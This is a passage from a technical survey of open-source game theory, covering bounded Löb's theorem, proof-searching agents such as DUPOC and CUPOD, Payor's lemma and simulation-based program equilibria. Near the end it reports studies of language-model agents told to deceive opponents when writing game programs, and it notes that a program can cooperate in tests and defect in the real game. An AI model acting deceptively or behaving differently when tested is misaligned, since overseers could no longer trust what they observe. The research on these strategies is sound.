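If k is very small, DUPOC(k) defects against everyone, even CooperateBot, because no proof is short enough. Most results about such agents therefore hold only when k is large. Slepnev's 2012 draft relied on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch (2016) proved one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the final paper as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019).

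### Löb's theorem with a limit

The notation □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly to bounded proofs, because PA can prove □ₖφ → φ for a particular k without proving φ. This happens when φ is a contradiction, ⊥. Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, so PA can prove, by checking each one, that none of them is a proof of ⊥. PA therefore proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ for each particular k, although it doesn't prove ⊥.

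Critch avoids this problem by treating k as a variable. Let p(k) be a statement about k, such as "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate". Suppose one proof shows, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, the system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Checking texts one by one doesn't satisfy the theorem's hypothesis, because it requires a new, longer proof for each k.

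The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about lg k symbols, where lg k is the number of binary digits in k. A billion, for example, has 30.
- It allows abbreviations within a proof.
- If φ has a proof of k symbols, then "φ has a proof of at most k symbols" has a proof of at most E(k) symbols, and the system can prove this general fact. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems.

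The limit f(k) must also grow faster than E applied to any multiple of lg k. If E(k) is proportional to k, then f(k) = k grows fast enough.

The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of proof lengths. In the sketch below, f(k) = k and m stands for (lg k)², which grows faster than lg k but much more slowly than k.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then p(k)". One proof of this equivalence covers every k. To apply it to a particular k, one only has to fill in that number, which adds a few times lg k symbols.
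2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols. By the fourth assumption, the statement that it has such a proof itself has a proof of at most E(m) symbols.
3. Combining these two proofs with line 1 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about m + E(m) plus a few times lg k, which is less than k when k is large.
4. So p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, and by the theorem's hypothesis p(k) is true.
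5. Lines 2 to 4 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then p(k). By line 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k), so the system has proved ψ(k) for every large k.
6. That proof also covers all large k at once. Filling in a particular k again adds only a few times lg k symbols, so when k is large enough, ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols.
7. By line 5, p(k) is true.

The argument works because a proof about all k has a fixed length. When k is a billion, a general proof of a few thousand symbols is far below the limit.

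Let p(k) be "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This implication follows from the program's text in the same way for every k, so the theorem applies, and two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate once k is large enough.

The result surprises most people. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument. Critch, Dennis and Russell later asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, and about 95 per cent expected the search to find no proof. A common reason was that an endless regress of proofs about proofs would not fit into k symbols. The proof avoids this regress by using ψ, which refers to its own provability.

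The two programs can differ. Critch's second theorem covers agents that cooperate whenever they can prove, within a length limit, that their opponent will cooperate. The limit includes an allowance for the length of the opponent's code. Any two such agents cooperate with each other if both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ and the programs have little else in common.

Agents can also cooperate without being certain of each other. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 95 per cent.

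Checking every text of up to k symbols would take far too long in practice, because the number of texts grows exponentially with k. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

### An agent that gives the benefit of the doubt

CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, because ten symbols are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

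For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC. CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, whereas DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects. The proof of mutual defection is the same as the proof of mutual cooperation for DUPOC, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

The same reasoning applies to the two Hi-Lo agents that play High unless they prove that their partner plays Low, so they still play Low when proof length is limited. The agent that looks first for a proof of High still plays High against a copy of itself.

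Critch and colleagues think organisations could behave similarly. Two institutions may cooperate only because they know too little about each other to predict defection. If they then open their records, each may find enough evidence to expect the other to defect, and that expectation may come true. They therefore recommend that institutions adopt policies like DUPOC's before becoming transparent. The theorem applies to institutions only by analogy, because it requires rules that an outsider can reason about as exactly as a program's code.

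### Matches that the bounded theorem did not settle

The 2022 paper lists ten open problems. Several concern matches in which one agent's choice depends on another agent's search failing. The bounded theorem can show that a search succeeds because its success would be self-fulfilling, but it gives no similar way to show that a search fails.

Two of these problems involve agents that look for a conditional statement. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation, and otherwise defects. For large k it cooperates with itself and with DUPOC(k). DIMCID(k) defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. The following problems matter most for coordination:

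- What do DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) do against each other?
- What do CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) do?
- What do DUPOC(k) and DIMCID(k) do?
- Is there a version of provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths?
- Is there a version of PrudentBot with a limit?
- Can an agent with a limit try several outcomes in order, when the later searches matter only if the earlier ones fail?

For the last problem, Critch and colleagues add a third action, "encroach", to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Encroaching is more tempting than defecting and does more harm. An agent might first search for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach if it finds neither. This is difficult because the second search has to take account of the first one's failure.

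Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. The two programs are nearly mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. If they do, DUPOC must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But the symmetry is not exact, because exchanging C and D in the programs' code doesn't exchange them in the part that checks proofs. If statements about cooperation had slightly shorter proofs than statements about defection, one program might find a proof when the other did not.

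### Exchanging the two actions

Duclaux and colleagues prove the conjecture for a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their system, S, is PA with two extra symbols, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection, and an axiom stating that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. S also includes the same axiom with the two symbols exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

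They call exchanging the two actions transposition. The argument has five steps.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The logical steps remain valid, the axioms of PA don't contain either symbol, and the additional axiom turns into its other version. The result is therefore also a proof, with exactly the same number of symbols.
2. Exchange C and D throughout a program, including in the statement it tries to prove. The transpose of DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k), and the transpose of CUPOD(k) is DUPOC(k).
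3. When a program looks for a proof of some statement, its transpose looks for a proof of the transposed statement. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail. So transposing both programs in a match reverses both actions.
4. Transposing DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) turns each into the other, so the match is the same as before with the players' positions swapped. By step 3, DUPOC(k)'s action is therefore the opposite of CUPOD(k)'s.
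5. The outcome is either (C, D) or (D, C), with DUPOC(k)'s action first. In the first case DUPOC(k) would cooperate with a defector, which it never does as long as S proves only truths. The outcome is therefore (D, C).

In step 3, exchanging c_C and c_D has to turn a reference to a program into a reference to its transpose. Sentences of arithmetic refer to a program by its code number. If that number were written as an ordinary numeral, the exchange would leave it unchanged, and a sentence about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by a formula that calculates its code from c_C and c_D.

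The result holds for every k, but only for S. The argument would not apply, for example, in a system where the two actions have codes of different lengths, because a proof and its transpose could then differ in length.

Transposition doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the argument also covers coordination games with two options. In such a game, a program never matches its transpose. For example, Ann's and Bob's driving agents required proof for different sides of the road, and Ann's agent is the transpose of Bob's. If both agents have the same proof limit, the cars collide, however large that limit is.

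### Checking the results in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues verified their results with the Lean proof checker. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The models' mistakes can't make an invalid proof pass, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step.

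The kernel can't check whether the definitions describe the intended programs and proofs. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that every result depends on, and they also rely on an existing library for mathematical logic. Someone verifying the work has to read the definitions and the theorem statements, but not all 159,000 lines.

About 96,000 of those lines prove one fact that Critch's theorem had assumed: a proof can be checked inside the system by another proof that isn't too long. Critch and colleagues assumed that the second proof's length is proportional to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the first's length. This much weaker bound is enough because Löb's argument applies it only to proofs whose length grows like (lg k)², and the sixteenth power of that is far below k when k is large.

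### An agent that always defects

In the same work, Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k, DIMCID(k) defects against every opponent. This refutes Critch and colleagues' claim, in an example they had marked as easy, that DIMCID(k) cooperates with CooperateBot. The claim seems right because DIMCID defects only if it proves that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and CooperateBot never defects.

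If there is a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects in some match, then the statement "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, its opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its first half is false. DIMCID(k) finds that proof and defects. A short proof of its defection therefore guarantees that it defects, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it defects for every large k, whatever the opponent does.

DIMCID makes the same mistake as the agent that leaves the $10 note, since the conditional it proves is true only because it doesn't cooperate.

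This also answers the question about DUPOC(k) and DIMCID(k). DIMCID(k) defects against everyone, so DUPOC(k) finds no proof that it cooperates, and both defect.

### The table of outcomes

Duclaux and colleagues studied the matches among twelve programs, including each program's match against itself, and determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings. The following table shows the results for five of the programs when k is large, with the row program's action first.

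| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC(k) | CUPOD(k) | CIMCIC(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **DUPOC(k)** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| **CUPOD(k)** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | open |
| **CIMCIC(k)** | C, C | D, D | C, C | open | C, C |

With the usual payoffs, DUPOC(k) does at least as well as CUPOD(k) against each of these opponents, whatever the answer to the open case. For many entries, the proofs show that the result holds for all k above some threshold but don't give the threshold.

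The researchers also tested which programs would survive in a population where those with higher payoffs become more common. They used eight of the twelve programs. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and if only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

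That result depends partly on the choice of programs. When the researchers added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight programs are also unsettled. If both are mutual cooperation, and not the outcome the researchers first assumed, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation and the other 41 are still at full defection when the simulation ends.

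### Why nine pairings remain open

All nine unsettled pairings include DUPOC or CIMCIC, which cooperate only after finding a proof. In each pairing, the result depends on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, a statement that is true only because another proof search fails.

One of DUPOC's opponents, CupodTrollBot(k), illustrates the problem. It searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC(k) there is no such proof, so it cooperates. DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot(k)'s own search of k symbols fails. If that proof is too long, DUPOC(k) defects and exploits its opponent.

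When a limited search for a proof fails, S can always prove that it failed, if only by listing every text within the limit and showing that none is the required proof. But Duclaux and colleagues show that for some searches, any proof of failure needs more than k symbols. They use a program that searches for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

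1. If there were a proof within k symbols that the program defects, the program would find it and cooperate. S would then have proved something false, so there is no such proof.
2. The search therefore fails, and the program defects.
3. If S could prove within k symbols that the program defects because its search failed, this would be the proof that step 1 ruled out.

The match between DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) is another example. CUPOD(k) cooperates because its search fails, and S can prove that it cooperates. But DUPOC(k) defects, so the shortest proof of CUPOD(k)'s cooperation has more than k symbols.

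Whether the same is true in the nine unsettled pairings is connected to how long certain proofs of consistency must be. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each particular n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0, so it must get longer as n grows. But if ε is small, this minimum is far below n. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols exists.

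In each unsettled pairing, if the program found its target proof within k symbols, S could prove in about k symbols that none of its proofs of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction. Showing that the search succeeds would therefore answer the open question. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main table that these searches fail, but they label this a convention and repeat the population analysis with the opposite assumption.

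The match between CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) involves two such searches. If CIMCIC(k) finds a proof that its cooperation implies CUPOD(k)'s, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but CUPOD(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes. The newer work shows what each outcome depends on, but not which outcome occurs.

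### PrudentBot with a limit

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. The unlimited version uses PA for the first proof and the stronger system PA+1 for the second, and it cooperates with itself. Duclaux and colleagues define a limited version, PrudentBot(k), which must find both proofs in S, each within k symbols.

PrudentBot(k) defects against CooperateBot, as intended. In several other matches its behaviour depends on the same open question about proof length.

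| Opponent of PrudentBot(k) | Outcome if the relevant proof doesn't fit into k symbols | Outcome if it does |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| CUPOD(k) | D, C | D, D |
| DUPOC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot(k) | D, D | C, C |

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit PrudentBot(k). Ann's program cooperates only if it can prove that Bob's program defects against DefectBot. Bob's program would defect, because it would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But to prove this, Ann's program has to prove that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails. If that takes more than k symbols, her program defects, and so does Bob's. If the proof is short enough, each program only has to prove that the other cooperates, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that both can.

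If the proof never fits within the limit k, two copies of PrudentBot(k) defect however large k is, although two unlimited PrudentBots cooperate. Raising the limit doesn't necessarily help, because each program has to prove that a search fails, and a higher limit makes that search longer.

In 2014 Barasz and colleagues expected limited versions of their agents to work if the parameters were right. The newer result doesn't refute this, because Duclaux and colleagues tested PrudentBot only with the same limit on both searches. The natural replacement for PA+1 is a second, larger limit K for the check on DefectBot. For any k, some K is large enough to allow a proof that a search limited to k symbols has failed. With such a K, both programs should pass that check and then cooperate for large k.

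Ann and Bob would still have to choose compatible limits. Ann's K must be large enough for a proof that Bob's search failed, and the length of that proof depends on Bob's k. If his k is much larger than she allowed for, her program may not finish the check. It would then defect even though Bob's program meets both of her conditions for cooperation.

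## 2019–2026: agreement without Löb's theorem

Proof-searching agents such as FairBot cooperate with their copies because of Löb's theorem, whose proof constructs a sentence that refers to its own provability. Agents can also reach agreement by using a simpler lemma about proofs, running each other's programs, or acting on incomplete information about each other.

### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, a post from 2023, Critch replaced Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor:

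If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Löb's theorem requires x to follow from "x is provable", whereas Payor's lemma requires x to follow from "it is provable that if x is provable, then x". *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* gives a proof of the lemma in six lines, each provable in PA.

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x" is true as well.
2. □x → □(□x → x). PA proves line 1, so a proof of x can be extended to a proof of "if x is provable, then x".
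3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis of the lemma.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA has proved line 4, so it also proves that line 4 is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so the proof could end by applying that theorem, but using line 3 a second time makes this unnecessary. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor □A → □□A, so the lemma holds even in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics.

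In the discussion of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a reader proves the lemma using worlds, where □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world accessible from it. Suppose x is false at some world. By the hypothesis, □(□x → x) is also false there, so some accessible world v has □x true and x false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a world accessible from v where x is false. This contradicts □x being true at v.

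### Cooperation in a group

Critch applies Payor's lemma to three agents. Let E be the statement "all three cooperate". Each agent cooperates if it finds a proof of □E → E, and otherwise defects. Together, the three rules imply □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma PA proves E and all three cooperate.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) explains the argument by calling a group trustworthy if its members cooperate whenever there is a proof that they will. The agents' rule is to cooperate if the group is provably trustworthy. If there is a proof that they all cooperate, then the group is provably trustworthy, so by their rule they cooperate. This argument is itself a proof that the group is trustworthy, so the agents can find it and cooperate.

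Critch estimates that this approach is about three times as efficient as those using Löb's theorem, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs. In PA, however, the agents behave exactly like agents that look for a proof of E itself. The new condition implies that E is provable, by the special axiom of GL, □(□E → E) → □E, and line 2 of the proof shows the converse.

The lemma proves that the agents cooperate with each other, but showing that nobody can exploit them takes a further argument. The statement □E → E is true whenever E has no proof, so a proof that E is unprovable would also give a proof of □E → E. If Carol replaced her agent with one that always defects, such a proof would make Ann's and Bob's agents cooperate with a defector. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA contains no proof that E is unprovable, so the agents are safe if they have no limit on proof length.

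Agents with a limit lose this protection, because PA can prove that E has no proof of up to k symbols. If that proof is short enough for Ann's and Bob's agents to find, they cooperate and Carol exploits them. It is not known whether the proof can be that short when both limits are about k. The answer depends on the same open question about consistency proofs that left nine of Duclaux and colleagues' pairings unsettled. An agent that looks for a proof of E itself doesn't have this weakness, since it cooperates only after proving that everyone does.

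A related construction from 2023 gives the three agents a shared process, X. Each agent cooperates if it finds a proof that X activates. X activates if it finds a proof that all three would cooperate if X's activation were provable.

1. □X → E. This combines the agents' rules.
2. □(□X → E). PA has proved line 1, so it proves that line 1 is provable.
3. X. This is X's own rule applied to line 2.
4. □X. PA has proved that X activates, so it proves that this is provable.
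5. E. This follows from lines 1 and 4.

This proof is even simpler, because the agents leave the most complicated part of the reasoning to X. But if someone tampers with X, or X checks proofs unreliably, the whole group may go wrong, whereas in Critch's version each agent does its own checking. In both versions the agents must already share a target, either the statement E or the process X. If they look for proofs of different outcomes, they can fail to coordinate, like the two driving agents.

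Payor's lemma may be most useful for agents that reason with probabilities. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Löb's theorem fails in theories where agents assign probabilities to logical statements, including statements about those same probabilities. Researchers have proposed a proof of a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma, which would give such agents a way to cooperate.

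### Simulating a partner

Two programs that always simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with an agent that has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this agent with ε set to 10 per cent. Ann's agent has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs Bob's agent, which has the same chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs Ann's agent again, and so on. The chain ends with probability 1, has ten levels on average, and has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of running to more than 100.

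The last program in the chain always cooperates, and every program before it copies that choice. So both agents always cooperate, even though each has only a 10 per cent chance of cooperating without running the other.

The small chance of stopping also leaves only one consistent outcome, so the agents don't need a cooperative oracle to select one. If p and q are the probabilities that Ann's and Bob's agents cooperate, then

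p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The only solution is p = q = 1.

Oesterheld compares the agent to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating at once corresponds to tit for tat's first move, and running the opponent's program corresponds to looking at the opponent's previous move. He generalises the method to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for games played once. These programs inherit properties of the original strategies and can therefore elicit the same responses.

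DefectBot can sometimes exploit the agent, which cooperates with it with probability ε. With payoffs of 3 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection, DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε. When ε is 10 per cent, this is 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A program that cooperates with probability q averages 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q against the agent. As long as ε is below 1/2, this is highest when the program always cooperates, so two copies of Oesterheld's agent are in a program equilibrium.

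Reducing ε limits the agent's losses against defectors but makes the simulations longer. When ε is 1 per cent, the chain of simulations has 100 levels on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the agent's problems. Like FairBot, the agent also fails to exploit CooperateBot. In AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses how much computation the simulations need and ways to avoid cooperating with CooperateBot.

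Oesterheld's agent also cooperates with a FairBot that has a high enough limit on proof length. Let φ be "Oesterheld's agent is certain to cooperate with FairBot". If φ has a short enough proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Oesterheld's agent then cooperates whether it stops at once or runs FairBot and copies it, so φ is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, φ has such a proof, and both agents cooperate. Ann and Bob therefore don't have to agree on whether to use simulation or proofs.

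### When simulating agents have different fixed choices

They do have to agree on what the agents choose when they stop. Suppose Ann and Bob are drivers again and need to keep to the same side. Ann's agent keeps left with probability 0.1, and otherwise copies a simulation of Bob's. Bob's agent keeps right with probability 0.1, and otherwise copies a simulation of Ann's. If a and b are the probabilities that Ann's and Bob's agents keep left, then

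a = 0.1 + 0.9b and b = 0.9a.

The solution is a ≈ 0.526 and b ≈ 0.474. Since the two agents randomise independently, their choices match with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is just under 1/2. Ann and Bob would do about as well by each tossing a fair coin. Reducing ε doesn't help, because it moves both probabilities closer to 1/2. This is still an improvement on the proof-searching driving agents, which collided every time.

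The same calculation shows what the programmers face in the Hi-Lo game. The table gives average payoffs with ε at 10 per cent.

| | Fixed choice High | Fixed choice Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed choice High** | 2, 2 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| **Fixed choice Low** | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

The programmers still have a coordination problem, but they lose less from a mismatch than in the original game. Ann should make High her agent's fixed choice if she thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that Bob will do the same. In the original game, the threshold for choosing High was 33 per cent.

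Two agents whose fixed choice is Low always play Low, but they are not in a program equilibrium. If Ann replaces her agent with a program that always plays High, Bob's agent copies it 90 per cent of the time, and she averages 1.8 instead of 1. Two agents whose fixed choice is High are in equilibrium, because no program could earn more than 2. However, when the options are left and right, the payoffs don't favour either pair of agents.

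In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates its partner and copies its choice gets 4 with a copy of itself. With a partner who always hunts hare, it averages 2.7, because it hunts stag alone one time in ten. The proof-searching hunter got 3 with the same partner, so simulation is slightly less safe.

### What simulation can achieve

With more than two players, agents using Oesterheld's method may never finish. Suppose three agents each cooperate immediately with probability 0.1, and otherwise simulate both of the others. Each simulation that doesn't stop starts two more, so their number tends to grow. The probability s that an agent eventually finishes satisfies s = 0.1 + 0.9s², because both simulations have to finish. The relevant solution is 1/9, so the agent has an 8/9 chance of never making a choice.

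A shared source of random numbers can prevent this, because it lets all the simulations at a given level stop together. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove a folk theorem for simulation-based programs that have such a source, and characterise the equilibria that their programs can reach without one. In both settings, the programs support a much wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's original agent. But without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

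Shared randomness doesn't solve every coordination problem. If the two driving agents with different fixed choices used the same random number at each level, their chains would always have the same length. One chain would end with Ann's agent and the other with Bob's, so the copied choices would always differ and the cars would collide every time instead of half the time.

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof search. If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its behaviour may be difficult or impossible, but another program can still run it. Simulation also avoids the fragility of programs that recognise only exact copies, because it treats two opponents the same if they act the same way.

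### Acting on partial information

Players often know something about a partner's program without having its full text. Duclaux and colleagues describe an earlier model by Oesterheld and four coauthors (2023), in which each program receives a single number measuring its similarity to its opponent and uses it to choose an action, or a probability for each action. For example, a program could cooperate only with sufficiently similar opponents. A player who switched to a program that defects might then reduce the similarity between the two programs and lose the opponent's cooperation.

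Duclaux and colleagues give each program more detailed information, namely the probability of each possible opponent. They adapt the eight programs from their population study, including DUPOC and CUPOD. An adapted program works out what the original would do against each possible opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents with which the original would cooperate, and cooperates if the total is at least a threshold called the caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the original would cooperate.

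This makes the adapted version of DUPOC exploitable. It may assign an 80 per cent probability to its opponent cooperating, and the opponent may still defect.

Each program assigns higher probabilities to candidates that resemble the actual opponent. The researchers generated these probabilities using two measures of similarity. Under the first, programs are similar if they take the same action against most of the eight opponents. Under the second, they are similar if few changes to the structure of one program's code would turn it into the other's.

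To compare the two methods, Duclaux and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the information removes. If H is the uncertainty in bits that remains on average, the information level is

t = 1 − H/log₂ 8 = 1 − H/3.

At t = 0 a program has no information about its opponent, and at t = 1 it can identify which of the eight programs it has met. The researchers tested the Prisoner's Dilemma at levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They computed the equilibria at each level and ran the same kind of population simulation as with full information. The table shows the lowest level at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

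| Caution level | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as t increases. At a caution level of 0.8, with similarity of behaviour, both players defect in every equilibrium when t is 0.47, but at 0.48 there is an equilibrium with full cooperation, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges, they instead cycle among several programs, with mutual cooperation in about 20 per cent of matches.

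These thresholds assume that certain proofs about failed searches don't fit within the programs' length limits. Whether they fit is an open question, which also affects the matches with full information. If they do, populations still reach full cooperation at high information levels, but there is no longer a single threshold. The exact numbers also depend on which eight programs are chosen.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that information about the opponent's program makes no difference to the possible outcomes if each player can always change what their own program does without changing what the opponent observes. More precisely, if the players don't randomise over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly the original game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. For example, if Bob can test Ann's program only on certain inputs, she can submit one that cooperates in the tests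 and defects in the actual game, and Bob's program can't respond because it doesn't detect the difference.

A second theorem shows that if a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, two programs that always take those actions are in a program equilibrium at every level of information about each other's program. Mutual defection therefore remained an equilibrium throughout the experiments. In the Hi-Lo game, two programs that always play Low are also in equilibrium.

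### Players who adjust a parameter

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with numbers that the players can change gradually. Each player chooses a parameter θ. Ann cooperates with probability σ(θ_Ann + γθ_Bob), where σ turns any number into a probability and σ(0) = 1/2. Bob's probability has the same form with the players swapped. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. If γ is 0, the players don't respond to each other.

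Each player repeatedly adjusts their own parameter in the direction that increases their own payoff. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. If R + T − P − S is positive, players who start near a 50 per cent chance of cooperating move towards cooperation when γ is above

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

and away from it when γ is below γ*. In simulations of four games with 20 random starts each, Todorov and colleagues found transitions close to this value.

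γ* is 0.5 for the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, and −1 for the Hi-Lo game, where High takes the place of cooperation. Since γ can't be negative, players in Hi-Lo who start near 50 per cent always move towards High.

However, they don't reach High from every starting point. If both players start with the same probability p of choosing the better option, one can use the derivatives that Todorov and colleagues give to work out which way the players move.

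- In the stag hunt, they move towards stag if p is above 3/(4(1 + γ)). This is 75 per cent without coupling but only 37.5 per cent when γ is 1.
- In the Hi-Lo game, they move towards High if p is above 1/3 and towards Low if p is below 1/3, whatever the coupling is.

Coupling makes the stag hunt easier because a player who becomes more willing to hunt stag also makes the partner more willing, which reduces the risk of hunting stag. In the Hi-Lo game, both players always receive the same payoff. When High is likely enough that Ann gains by choosing it more often, she also gains if Bob does, and the same is true of Low. Coupling therefore makes the players learn faster without changing which option they move toward, so players who start out expecting Low from each other still learn to play Low.

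The result describes only how players learn once the coupling is in place. Todorov and colleagues also let players learn the coupling, using a small neural network. Those who started with strong coupling reached high payoffs, but those who started with none did not reliably learn it. Moving towards cooperation also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. In one Prisoner's Dilemma with γ at 0.7, a player could gain by leaving the point of greatest cooperation.

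### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that receive each other's code. They first tested whether models can understand such programs by giving them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time after they also scrambled the other names in the code.

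In the main experiment, agents based on the Kimi K2 model wrote Python programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. In the Coin Game, a player gains one point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one of those coins. The agents wrote new programs ten times in each run, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

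The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon wrote simpler programs, usually variants of tit for tat that responded to previous moves. In the Coin Game, one agent told to deceive wrote a program that predicted the opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing. Overall, agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

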